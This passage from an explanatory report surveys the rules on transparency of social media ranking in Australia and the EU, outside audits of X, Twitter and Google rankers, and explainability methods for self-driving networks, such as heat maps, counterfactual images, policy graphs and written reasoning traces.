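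The details in Australia depend on rules that the communications minister has yet to make. Section 26(4) of the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lets the minister require certain services to provide "user empowerment tools". Section 26(6) defines these as tools that let users manage how features such as recommendations work for them. These provisions don't require services to describe their ranking in general or explain individual decisions. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so the final section numbers may differ.

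Other parts of the draft would provide information about ranking mainly to the regulator and researchers. Section 26A requires a written risk assessment at least once a year that identifies the design features that create each risk. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can demand a copy within 30 days. Under section 205C, the government may make rules that give approved university researchers access to platforms' data, and section 205H allows these researchers to use fake accounts even where a platform's terms forbid it. According to Biometric Update, DIGI, a lobby group for technology companies, objects that the regulator's own powers to use fake accounts and obtain information about people's use of online services raise serious privacy issues.

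Under the Australian bill, the research has to concern online safety, which may exclude important questions about feeds. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) contrasts the bill's "narrow protections" with the EU's DSA, in which risks to elections, media freedom and free expression are central. A researcher testing whether a feed favours one party might get data under the DSA but not under the Australian bill.

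### Enforcement

The European Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. The decision concerned three duties:

- Article 25, which bans deceptive design. X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were.
- Article 39, which requires a searchable archive of advertisements. X's archive lacked information such as the content of an advertisement and who had paid for it, and was slow to use.
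- Article 40(12), which gives researchers access to publicly available data. X's terms forbade researchers to collect such data independently, and its procedures got in their way.

None of these duties requires X to explain its ranking, so X was not fined for failing to do so. Article 40(12) matters indirectly, because outsiders need data to check what a platform says about its ranking. In a separate investigation, open since December 2023, the Commission is examining whether X assesses and reduces the risks its recommender creates. In January 2026 it extended that investigation to X's switch to a ranker based on Grok.

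The duties on ranking have had some effect elsewhere. In June 2025 the European Commission made commitments by the shopping site AliExpress legally binding, including greater transparency about its recommender system. The clearest ruling on feeds came from a court in Amsterdam. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram hid the feed without profiling and switched back to the profiled one when users reopened the app. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta appealed.

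Australia's government seems to have learned from such disputes, since it promises a notification and a lasting default. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* cites analysts who said platforms had got round the EU duty by making the option hard to find. It dates that duty to 2023, while Khaleej Times' *Australia proposes to let users switch off social media algorithms* (2026) gives 2024, probably because the DSA began to apply to the first very large platforms in August 2023 and to platforms in general in February 2024.

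Even an easy opt-out may attract few users. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, told The Straits Times that social media encourages an "inertia" that keeps people scrolling passively, and she questions how many will opt out.

### The case for secrecy

Platforms argue that detailed explanations would help people manipulate the ranking. Search engines have fought such manipulation for decades, because site owners repeat keywords or buy links to rank higher. EU law makes some allowance for this concern in Article 5(6) of the platform-to-business regulation, under which search engines and platforms do not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results.

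The strength of the argument depends on what a notice discloses. Suppose a notice showed that a 4% chance of a like had added 0.02 points to a post's score. Dividing 0.02 by 0.04 gives the weight of a like, 0.5, and a few more notices would reveal the whole formula. Even so, X was sensible to publish its weights but not its systems for detecting rule violations. A spammer who knows which phrase triggers a filter can avoid it, but one who knows that copied links add a lot to a post's score still has to get people, or convincing fake accounts, to copy them.

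Platforms seldom mention that hiding the main ranking parameters hurts honest amateurs more than professional manipulators. Marketing firms can test hundreds of pages or posts and work out roughly what ranks well, but a small shop or an occasional author can't.

Trade secrets are a separate concern, because a competitor could copy a ranker that took years to develop. But the law can limit who sees the information. Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers must be vetted before they get a platform's internal data. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask the regulator to change it, but must propose another way to supply the data. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how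 much the person who asked may see.

Some explanations would disclose very little. A counterfactual like the one about the marathon post and the pasta recipe contains no weights and mentions only the user's own actions. Someone with thousands of fake accounts could still learn about the ranker by collecting these explanations, but a platform could limit how many it gives each account. The computation they require is a better reason not to offer them on every post than the risk to trade secrets.

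## Studying feeds and search engines from outside

Outsiders can't run X's live ranking model, and most platforms publish even less than X does. But outsiders can change what goes into a feed, or compare its output with something else, and measure the difference. Such an audit doesn't rely on the company's own description of its model. Researchers mainly use four designs.

| Design | What it can establish | Main confound |
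|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How one recorded action changes later recommendations | Scripted accounts don't behave like people |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw and what they clicked | Volunteers may be unusual, and their feeds reflect their own choices as well as the ranker's |
| Ranked feed compared with a chronological one | What the ranker promotes, or how it affects users | The ranker has already influenced whom people follow, and so what the chronological feed contains |
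| Browser tool that reorders a live feed | How one kind of post affects the people who see it | The new order is the researchers' own, and moving one kind of post changes the rest of the mix |

A researcher can give two automated accounts the same history, have only one of them click a button, and compare their feeds afterwards. This takes many pairs, because identical accounts also get different posts by chance. The weakness of this design is that automated accounts may get different results from real users. In tests, YouTube's "Not interested" button worked far better for automated accounts than for Mozilla's volunteers. A scripted account can also reach extreme videos by a route that few people take. Viewers often reached such videos on YouTube through subscriptions or links from other sites, according to studies described in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive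 content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). Before those studies, many people suspected YouTube of leading viewers to the videos down "rabbit holes".

Donated data come from real users, but often from too few for precise estimates. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi estimated how much Twitter's ranker amplified tweets from accounts that their volunteers followed. For 51 far-left volunteers, it amplified tweets from far-left accounts by 21.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% to 42.6%. It seemed to reduce tweets from right-leaning accounts by 11.2%, but the interval ran from −32.8% to +12.4%, so there may have been no reduction.

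### What Twitter's ranker promoted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and politics, reported how each tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary:

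$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{mean for ranked tweets} - \text{mean for chronological tweets}}{\text{SD of chronological tweets}}$$

| Rating | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
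| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranker promoted angry, partisan tweets. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to the ones the ranker selected. Ratings of the tweets' content by GPT-4, a language model, gave broadly the same results, so the participants' own politics probably don't explain them.

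Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. A platform that ranked by stated preferences might therefore show people even less from their opponents. But it would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so it might find polite ones from the other side that people were happy to read.

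### Switching X's ranker on and off

Comparing two feeds shows what a ranker promotes, but not what happens to people who use it for weeks. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed and the rest had used the chronological one, so the assignment switched the ranker on for some people, switched it off for others and changed nothing for the rest.

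The table gives the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the same feed.

| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Republican issues, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
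| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranker on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. A small sample can't explain the second result, since about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

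Gauthier and colleagues think the effects were lopsided because people who got the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept seeing their posts after switching the ranker off. As evidence, they found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranker on contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also react differently to a ranker. They were older and more educated on average. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality.

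The 9 points also show how serious the confound in the table of designs can be. If a ranker changes whom people follow, it also influences their chronological feed, and comparing the two feeds misses that part of its influence. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred of the participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Democrats, too, saw a larger share of conservative posts in the ranked feed. This and the finding that the ranker favoured far-left accounts for far-left volunteers can both be true, because the volunteers' figures cover only accounts they followed, and X's ranked feed adds posts from accounts that users don't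 follow.

These results partly support Gregor Wiedemann's claim that X's model favours right-wing populists because their posts provoke strong reactions. The ranker promoted conservative posts, and the posts it chose had nearly five times as many likes on average. But the experiment can't show that the reactions caused the political tilt, and it tested an older ranker than the one Wiedemann discussed.

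### Reordering a live feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, tested one kind of post instead of a whole ranker. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. When a participant opened X's "For You" feed, a browser extension intercepted the posts and sent them to a server, where a language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The system counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The reordered feed appeared after about three seconds, and the control groups had the same delay.

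The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, with 1,256 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for one group and added them for another for a week. Each group had its own controls.

Participants who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their controls felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw 23% more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. However, the two experiments gave opposite results, as expected if hostile posts worsen feelings towards the other party, and short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern.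 Nobody knows how long the effects last, since the final survey came the day after the experiment.

The design makes it hard to separate the effect of hostility from the effect of politics in general. About a third of the political posts in the original feeds were hostile, so moving those down also left less politics near the top. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds. X might never have shown those posts to the participant who received them.

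Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's own ranker on feelings towards the other party. This is probably because switching between X's two feeds changes what users see far less than removing nine in ten hostile posts does. The reordering experiment shows how hostile posts affect readers, but not why X's ranker selects them.

### Stated values and the "For You" feed

In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* reported that X's ranker fills feeds with posts that conflict with users' values. The underlying study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. A language model labelled the values in each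 post. The analysis covered only posts from followed accounts, so strangers' posts could not affect the comparison, unlike in the 2023 experiment.

Epstein and colleagues then compared each person's ranking of the values with how common the values were in posts from accounts they followed, and with how strongly X promoted them. The average correlation was 0.30 for the followed accounts' posts but −0.15 for X's promotion (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a second study, the correlation with X's promotion was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch between people's values and what X promoted therefore seems real for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

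Participants' likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched their values, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. Only replies differed, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The Stanford article therefore overstates the result when it reports that people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that X, which gives predicted replies a large weight, then shows them more such posts. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. Replies also made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, which would be about 65 of the 961 reactions in the analysis if the same share holds there.

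Milli and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because they asked people about the tweets themselves. It also supports a narrower conclusion, that people disliked the political tweets the ranker selected but not its selections in general.

Members of the same team tried to remedy this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), in which Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues reordered people's X feeds by the values those people considered important. In a blind comparison, participants could tell the new feed from the original, although less easily when it combined several values in complicated ways. Epstein told Stanford HAI that such a tool could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes. Milli and colleagues found the same risk when they ranked by stated preferences.

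### What Google showed and what people chose

A search engine has no chronological version to use as a baseline, so Robertson, Green and colleagues compared the results Google showed people with the pages they chose to visit (*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to*, 2023). Their browser extension recorded participants' search results, which ones they clicked and their wider browsing around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. According to Northeastern University, the sample was 102,114 results for 275 people in the first period and 226,035 results for 418 people in the second.

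The researchers scored each news source by which party's supporters tended to share it. People's political leanings had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how partisan their search results were, and a more consistent one with what they clicked. People also visited unreliable sites more often than Google showed them such sites. According to Nature Asia, the gap was largest among strongly right-wing users.

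The study makes it unlikely that Google was the main source of these people's partisan news, but it doesn't show that Google's ranking has no influence. People wrote their own queries, so a partisan result may reflect the query as much as the ranking, and nobody saw a differently ranked page for the same query.

Later audits of AI answers have mostly reversed the design. In the 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, the researchers ran their own searches, which let them control the queries but couldn't show how users reacted. Combining the two approaches would now be harder, because someone who reads an overview and clicks nothing has still received information from Google, which a count of page visits would miss.

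### An average can't explain one post

All these results describe what a system does on average. If a user's first 100 ranked posts include 17 conservative ones, and the chronological feed would have had 15, the audit can't be used to attribute two particular posts to the ranker or to explain why any of the 17 appeared. The ranker may also promote conservative posts to some users and demote them for others, which the average could hide.

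Several mechanisms could produce the same average. X's ranker might promote conservative posts because it predicts more replies to them, because it demotes the news organisations that would otherwise fill the feed, or because someone wrote a rule to promote them. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need the ranker's predictions, or an experiment that changed one of these factors and kept the rest the same.

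An outside audit has the advantage of working the same way whether the ranker is a neural network with billions of parameters or a list of handwritten rules. A platform would also find it hard to fool an audit of real users' feeds. The classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP gave unbiased outputs only on artificial records, and donated feeds contain none. Audits that use automated accounts are easier to fool, because a platform that detects the accounts can treat them differently.

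### How quickly the results age

Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its ranker during a study without telling the researchers. In a randomised experiment, such a change affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average over versions that nobody can identify.

Publishing these studies takes much longer than running the experiments. Milli and colleagues published their results two years after collecting the tweets. Gauthier and colleagues finished their survey in September 2023 and published in February 2026, a month after X released the code of its new Grok-based ranker. The feeds that Epstein and colleagues studied were almost two years old when Stanford reported on them, and their argument about replies cites a weight that Twitter published in 2023. All of these studies describe rankers from before the Grok release, although the news coverage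 used the present tense.

Some findings should last longer than others. A new ranker wouldn't necessarily change the result of the reordering experiment, because how people react to hostile posts depends on the people and the political climate. Findings about what X promotes can become outdated after one update to the model or its weights. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, in a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, point out that findings also don't transfer easily between platforms. They recommend methods that researchers can adapt as platforms change, and consider the reordering extension one of them.

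Researchers could rerun the same extension after every major update and compare the results. They would need new volunteers each time and the platform's tolerance, or a legal right to the data, such as the one the EU enforced against X.

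## What a driving network responds to in the camera image

An engineer with a driving network and a recorded drive can run the network on a camera image, change one thing in the image, run it again and compare the outputs. Outside auditors of a social media feed can't do this kind of experiment. The experiment is useful because the most common kind of explanation, a heat map laid over the image, can highlight things that had no effect on the driving.

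### Heat maps from gradients and attention

GradCAM makes a heat map from gradients. A late layer of an image network contains a stack of coarse maps, and each map $A^k$ has high values where the network has found a certain pattern, such as part of a wheel. For one output, say the score for "brake", GradCAM computes how fast the score would rise if the values in each map rose. The average over a map gives its weight $\alpha_k$, and the heat map is

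$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

A bright region in a GradCAM heatmap contains patterns that raise the score for "brake". GradCAM passed the weight-randomisation test, but an engineer can't learn from its gradients what the car would have done if the pedestrian had not been there.

The network itself produces attention weights. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict a human driver's steering from an image of 80 by 160 pixels. The network divides the image into 200 cells and gives each a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight before predicting the steering. Enlarging and smoothing the grid of weights produces the heat map.

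A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing directly to the steering. A high weight is less informative, because it only means that the cell's features reach the later layers, which may not use them. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network has to pass these areas on so that later layers can detect any sign there, so the areas look important on the heat map even when there is no sign.

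The heat map also depends on a training setting that encourages the network to spread its attention. With three values of this setting, the average steering error on one dataset was 2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees, but the maps for the higher values covered wider areas. Networks that steer about equally well can therefore have quite different heat maps. A similar network without attention had about the same error, 2.54 degrees.

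### Masking the highlighted regions

Kim and Canny address this by testing each highlighted region. They pick 500 random points, mostly where attention is high, and group neighbouring points into blobs. They then black out one blob at a time, run the network again, and remove the blob from the heat map if masking it made no real difference. By this test, 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another were spurious.

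Kim and Canny say they keep the blobs that affect the network's output, but their procedure measures how much worse the steering prediction gets when a blob is masked. A blob that pulled the steering in the wrong direction could therefore be discarded, although an engineer would want to know about it. Masking also has the same two problems as deleting words from a document. It misses features that substitute for each other, such as the left and right lane markings, and it puts a black patch on the road that is unlike anything in the training images.

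### Braking because the brake light is on

A region can pass the masking test and still be the wrong thing for a car to respond to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive by imitating a person. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake only when the light is on. That works on the recordings, where the human driver has already pressed the pedal. When the network is driving, the light is off to begin with, so the network never brakes.

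De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and many later researchers call it causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the light coming on. The light and the braking are therefore correlated in the data, although the light does not cause the braking.

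The brake light example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite results from Wang and others in the realistic streets of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks had the same design, but one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
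| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted human driving better but drove worse. The number of collisions varied so much that it would prove little alone, but this network did worse on all three measures of driving. The table doesn't show why. De Haan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with the game Pong, in which they printed the player's previous move on the screen. The network that saw this move predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but scored lower when it played.

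A good heat map of the first driving network would highlight the brake light, and masking the light would confirm that it affects the network's braking. This explanation would be faithful. It would also be valuable, because the network's accuracy on recordings would not reveal the fault.

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then let versions with different subsets drive and score the results, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most. Two inputs, such as the pedestrian and the light, have only four subsets, but $n$ inputs have $2^n$, which soon becomes too many to test one by one. They therefore fit a linear model to estimate how much each input helps. The method assumes that the inputs are already separated into factors, and the pixels of a camera image are not. It is also acceptable only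 in a simulator to let a version drive that ignores pedestrians. *GABRIL* (2025) proposes instead to guide the training with records of where people look. This might work well for the brake light, since drivers have little reason to look at it.

### Models that name objects and reasons

A heat map can show that a network responded to a crossing, but not whether the pedestrian or the traffic light mattered. Some researchers therefore train models to name the reasons. They often use BDD-OIA, a 2020 dataset containing the last frame of each of 22,835 five-second driving videos. For each frame, human annotators marked which of four actions (such as "stop/slow down") and which of 21 reasons (such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: rider") applied.

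The table gives the F1 scores that *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) reports for its own model and several earlier ones. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the annotators' labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The last column averages over the categories, so rare reasons count as much as common ones.

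| Model | Actions | Reasons | Reasons, average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIA, the original model | 0.734 | 0.422 | 0.208 |
| CBM | 0.661 | 0.412 | 0.292 |
| CBM-AUC | 0.704 | 0.522 | 0.342 |
| NLE-DM | 0.733 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| ABIM | 0.734 | 0.537 | 0.335 |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues | 0.710 | 0.551 | 0.384 |

Since 2020 the models have improved at naming reasons but not at choosing actions. They still do badly on rare reasons. The 2026 model scored 0.795 for traffic lights but only 0.114 for riders, who appear in 233 images, and zero for three other categories.

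The labels record what a person looking at the image considered a good reason, so even a perfect score would not make the model's reasons faithful. In the 2026 model, the part that names reasons receives the action probabilities as an input, because Hosseini Azad and colleagues think an explanation has to be based on the decision it explains. As a result, the stated reason comes after the action and can't change it. In one rainy scene, the model correctly named an obstacle on the left but still chose "turn left".

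Knowing the action also makes the reasons easier to guess, since "traffic light is green" is a reason only for moving forward. When the researchers supplied the correct actions to a version trained only to name reasons, its score rose to 0.607. They also present GradCAM heat maps as support for the stated reasons, but they computed these maps from an equal mix of the action and reason scores. A match between the map and the reason is therefore weak evidence about what determined the action, because the map is partly based on the reason scores.

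Hosseini Azad and colleagues also introduce a joint score, which gives credit only if the action and the reason are both correct. Their model scored 0.487, which they interpret as making the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases. But the joint score is an F1 score, not a share of cases, and "correct" only means that the model agreed with the annotators.

CBM, a concept bottleneck model, reverses the order by first scoring the named concepts and then computing the action from those scores alone, so the reasons determine the action. In the table it is less accurate on actions than the original model, at 0.661 against 0.734. CBM-AUC makes up more than half of the difference by adding concepts the model learns without labels, but part of the decision then depends on concepts nobody has named.

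*Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Zarghani, Ebrahimi and Malekesfandiari, 2025) reports a much higher accuracy of 92.5% for a model that predicts the action and writes a reason. This figure calls for caution because the model's inputs include text descriptions that a car on the road would not have, such as "Slow down due to pedestrian crossing", which contain both the action and the reason.

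### Explanations that change with a little noise

In *DRIVE*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested the stability of explanations from DCG, a concept bottleneck model. DCG compares each camera frame with a list of written scene descriptions and uses the similarity scores to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The highest-scoring descriptions serve as the explanation. Lai and colleagues added random noise to the images and measured what share of these descriptions stayed the same.

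With moderate noise, only 34% of the top descriptions remained, although the steering error rose only from 2.34 to 2.57. With slightly more noise, 27% remained. Replacing a tenth of the descriptions with synonyms and retraining the model left an overlap of 30%.

The explanations may still be faithful, since the model computes its output from the similarities. Many descriptions of a highway probably fit the same frame almost equally well, so a little noise can change their ranking without changing the steering. But someone who reads only the top few could get different explanations of the same decision from two nearly identical images.

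Lai and colleagues then trained the model further, penalizing changes in the top descriptions and in the output. The overlap under noise rose to 49% and 41%. They call the resulting explanations faithful, but the experiment only shows that they are more stable, and a model could give the same wrong reason every time. The retrained model's steering error was also much lower on noisy images (0.67) than on clean ones (2.32), and it is hard to see why noise would help so much.

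### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what would have had to look different for the network to decide differently. To find one, a program searches for a new image $x'$ that minimises

$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(x'),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, \|x' - x\|_1$$

where $x$ is the original image, $f$ is the driving network and $y'$ is the other decision, such as "go" instead of "stop". The first term is small when the network makes the other decision. The second adds up the changes to the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes.

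Searching directly for pixel changes that flip the decision can produce a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore often use a generative network to keep the images realistic, and search its internal description of the scene for the smallest change that flips the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes two such methods. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene fixed and edits the appearance of its parts, so it might turn a traffic light green but can't move a car. OCTET extends STEEX to individual objects, and can move them as well as change their appearance. The survey also describes a simpler test, which removes an object from the scene and checks whether the decision changes from "Stop" to "Go".

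An engineer can use these images to look for biases. Suppose that in many images, the smallest change that makes a network allow a right turn is removing a parked car on the left. The network has probably learned a coincidence from its training data, because a car parked on the left shouldn't prevent a right turn. A single image would not be enough to show this, since the search may have found one of several equally small changes.

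The generative network can also mislead, because it may alter shadows or road texture along with the traffic light, and the driving network may have responded to those changes. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that methods that use generative models to make images realistic often produce explanations that don't match the decision logic of the model being explained.

Choosing images that make sense to people can conflict with choosing images that reveal faults. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) argues that changing the content of a road sign explains a "go" decision far better than an edit unrelated to the cause, and its method steers the search towards meaningful changes. This is reasonable for a network that responds to the sign. But if a network brakes because of the dashboard light, the faithful counterfactual is an image with the light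 switched off, and a search that favours sensible edits might miss it.

### Detected objects and predicted paths

People can read a driving system's detected objects and predicted paths, but what these explain depends on whether the planner uses them. In DeepDriving, a 2015 system, a network estimates quantities such as the curvature of the lane and the distance to the car in front, and a simple controller computes the steering from these alone. If the estimated distance is wrong, an engineer can trace its effect on the steering. According to Kim and Canny, who developed a competing method, this design made control at least 40% less accurate.

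An end-to-end model can instead draw boxes around objects and plan a trajectory in two separate branches that share the same early layers. The boxes help engineers find faults in those layers. But the planning branch doesn't use the boxes, so a box around a pedestrian doesn't show that the pedestrian affected the trajectory. An engineer can check which design a system has by deleting the pedestrian from the list of detected objects and running the planner again. If the planner doesn't use the list, the trajectory will stay the same.

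### Policy graphs

A policy graph summarises how the car behaves without examining the network. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, built one from 830 short drives in nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. They described the state at each moment by eleven features, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead, and gave each action a label such as "Brake". The graph records how often each action followed each state, and which state came next.

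The researchers then wrote a list of "desires", each of which pairs a set of states with suitable actions. For example, the desire to let a pedestrian cross applies when the car is moving and there is a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the suitable actions are braking or stopping. The "intention" for a desire is the probability that the car will fulfil it from its present state. It refers to a frequency in the recordings, not a state of mind. In an invented example, the car brakes for the pedestrian 70% of the time in one state, and 20% of the time moves to another state in which it brakes half the time. The intention in the first state is then 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

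With a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributed at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and the car fulfilled these intentions with a probability of 92.0%. Both figures describe the drives used to calculate the graph's probabilities, so they don't show how well it would predict new drives. The graph also revealed some behaviour worth checking: when it attributed an intention to let a pedestrian cross, the car failed to slow down or stop 16.4% of the time. Montese and colleagues suggest harmless explanations, such as pedestrians in another lane.

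One scene shows how much the explanations depend on the list of desires. The recorded car braked when another car cut in. The method's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, for which the expected gain in intention was only 0.008. It could not give avoiding a collision as the reason because that was not on the list. In the same scene, the graph registered an earlier lane change too late because the dataset's map lacked part of a lane divider. The dataset also does not record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated them all as red.

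A regulator can use a policy graph to measure how often a car slows for pedestrians without any access to its software. But the same procedure would work on recordings of a human driver, and it can't show what in the camera image made the car brake.

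## Written reasons from driving models, and whether they affect the driving

Some driving models write a short reason, such as "slowing for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they plan a path. Unlike a policy graph, this text comes from the network that drives the car, and people can read it without training. But the network might plan the same path if the text were different or missing.

### From BDD-X to models that write while driving

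The earliest reasons came from people. For BDD-X, a dataset published in 2018, annotators watched recorded drives and wrote down what the driver did and why. Like the labels in BDD-OIA, their sentences give an onlooker's reasons. These may not match the driver's reasons, and are even less certain to match those of a model trained on the sentences.

In 2023, Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, presented LINGO-1, which commented on a drive but didn't control the car. LINGO-2, presented a year later, both commented and drove. Engineers call such a system a vision-language-action model because it takes in images and text and produces text and actions. The text it writes before or alongside an action is called its reasoning trace.

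Researchers later used language models to write reasons for driving decisions in bulk. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises many of the resulting datasets. Some reasons are too vague to identify a decision ("be cautious"), and some mention irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Others cite events that happened after the driver had acted, because the labeller saw the whole video.

### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

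Alpamayo-R1 receives camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason then writes what Nvidia calls a chain of causation, which links a driving decision to its causes. In the released models, the chain is a single sentence.

A smaller network, the trajectory decoder, plans roughly the next six seconds as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and how sharply its path curves. The decoder starts with random numbers, $\mathbf{a}_0$, and corrects them in small steps:

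$$\mathbf{a}_{t+\delta} = \mathbf{a}_t + \delta\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{a}_t,\, o,\, \text{reason})$$

Here $o$ stands for the images and the motion record, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a learned function that gives the direction of the correction. With $\delta = 0.1$, the decoder takes ten steps. A standard formula for vehicle motion then turns the accelerations and curves into positions on the road.

The function $\mathbf{v}$ takes both $o$ and the reason as inputs. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, Alpamayo-R1 can therefore brake for a pedestrian its reason doesn't mention, or fail to brake for one it does mention.

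### How Nvidia labelled the reasons

Nvidia's training data contain 700,000 video segments with written reasons. The labeller starts from a key moment, typically half a second before the driver changes speed or direction. The labeller watches the two seconds before this moment and lists what might matter, such as a red light or a cyclist. After making this list, the labeller watches the next six seconds and chooses what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. The written reason must connect this decision with causes from the first list, so it can't include later events.

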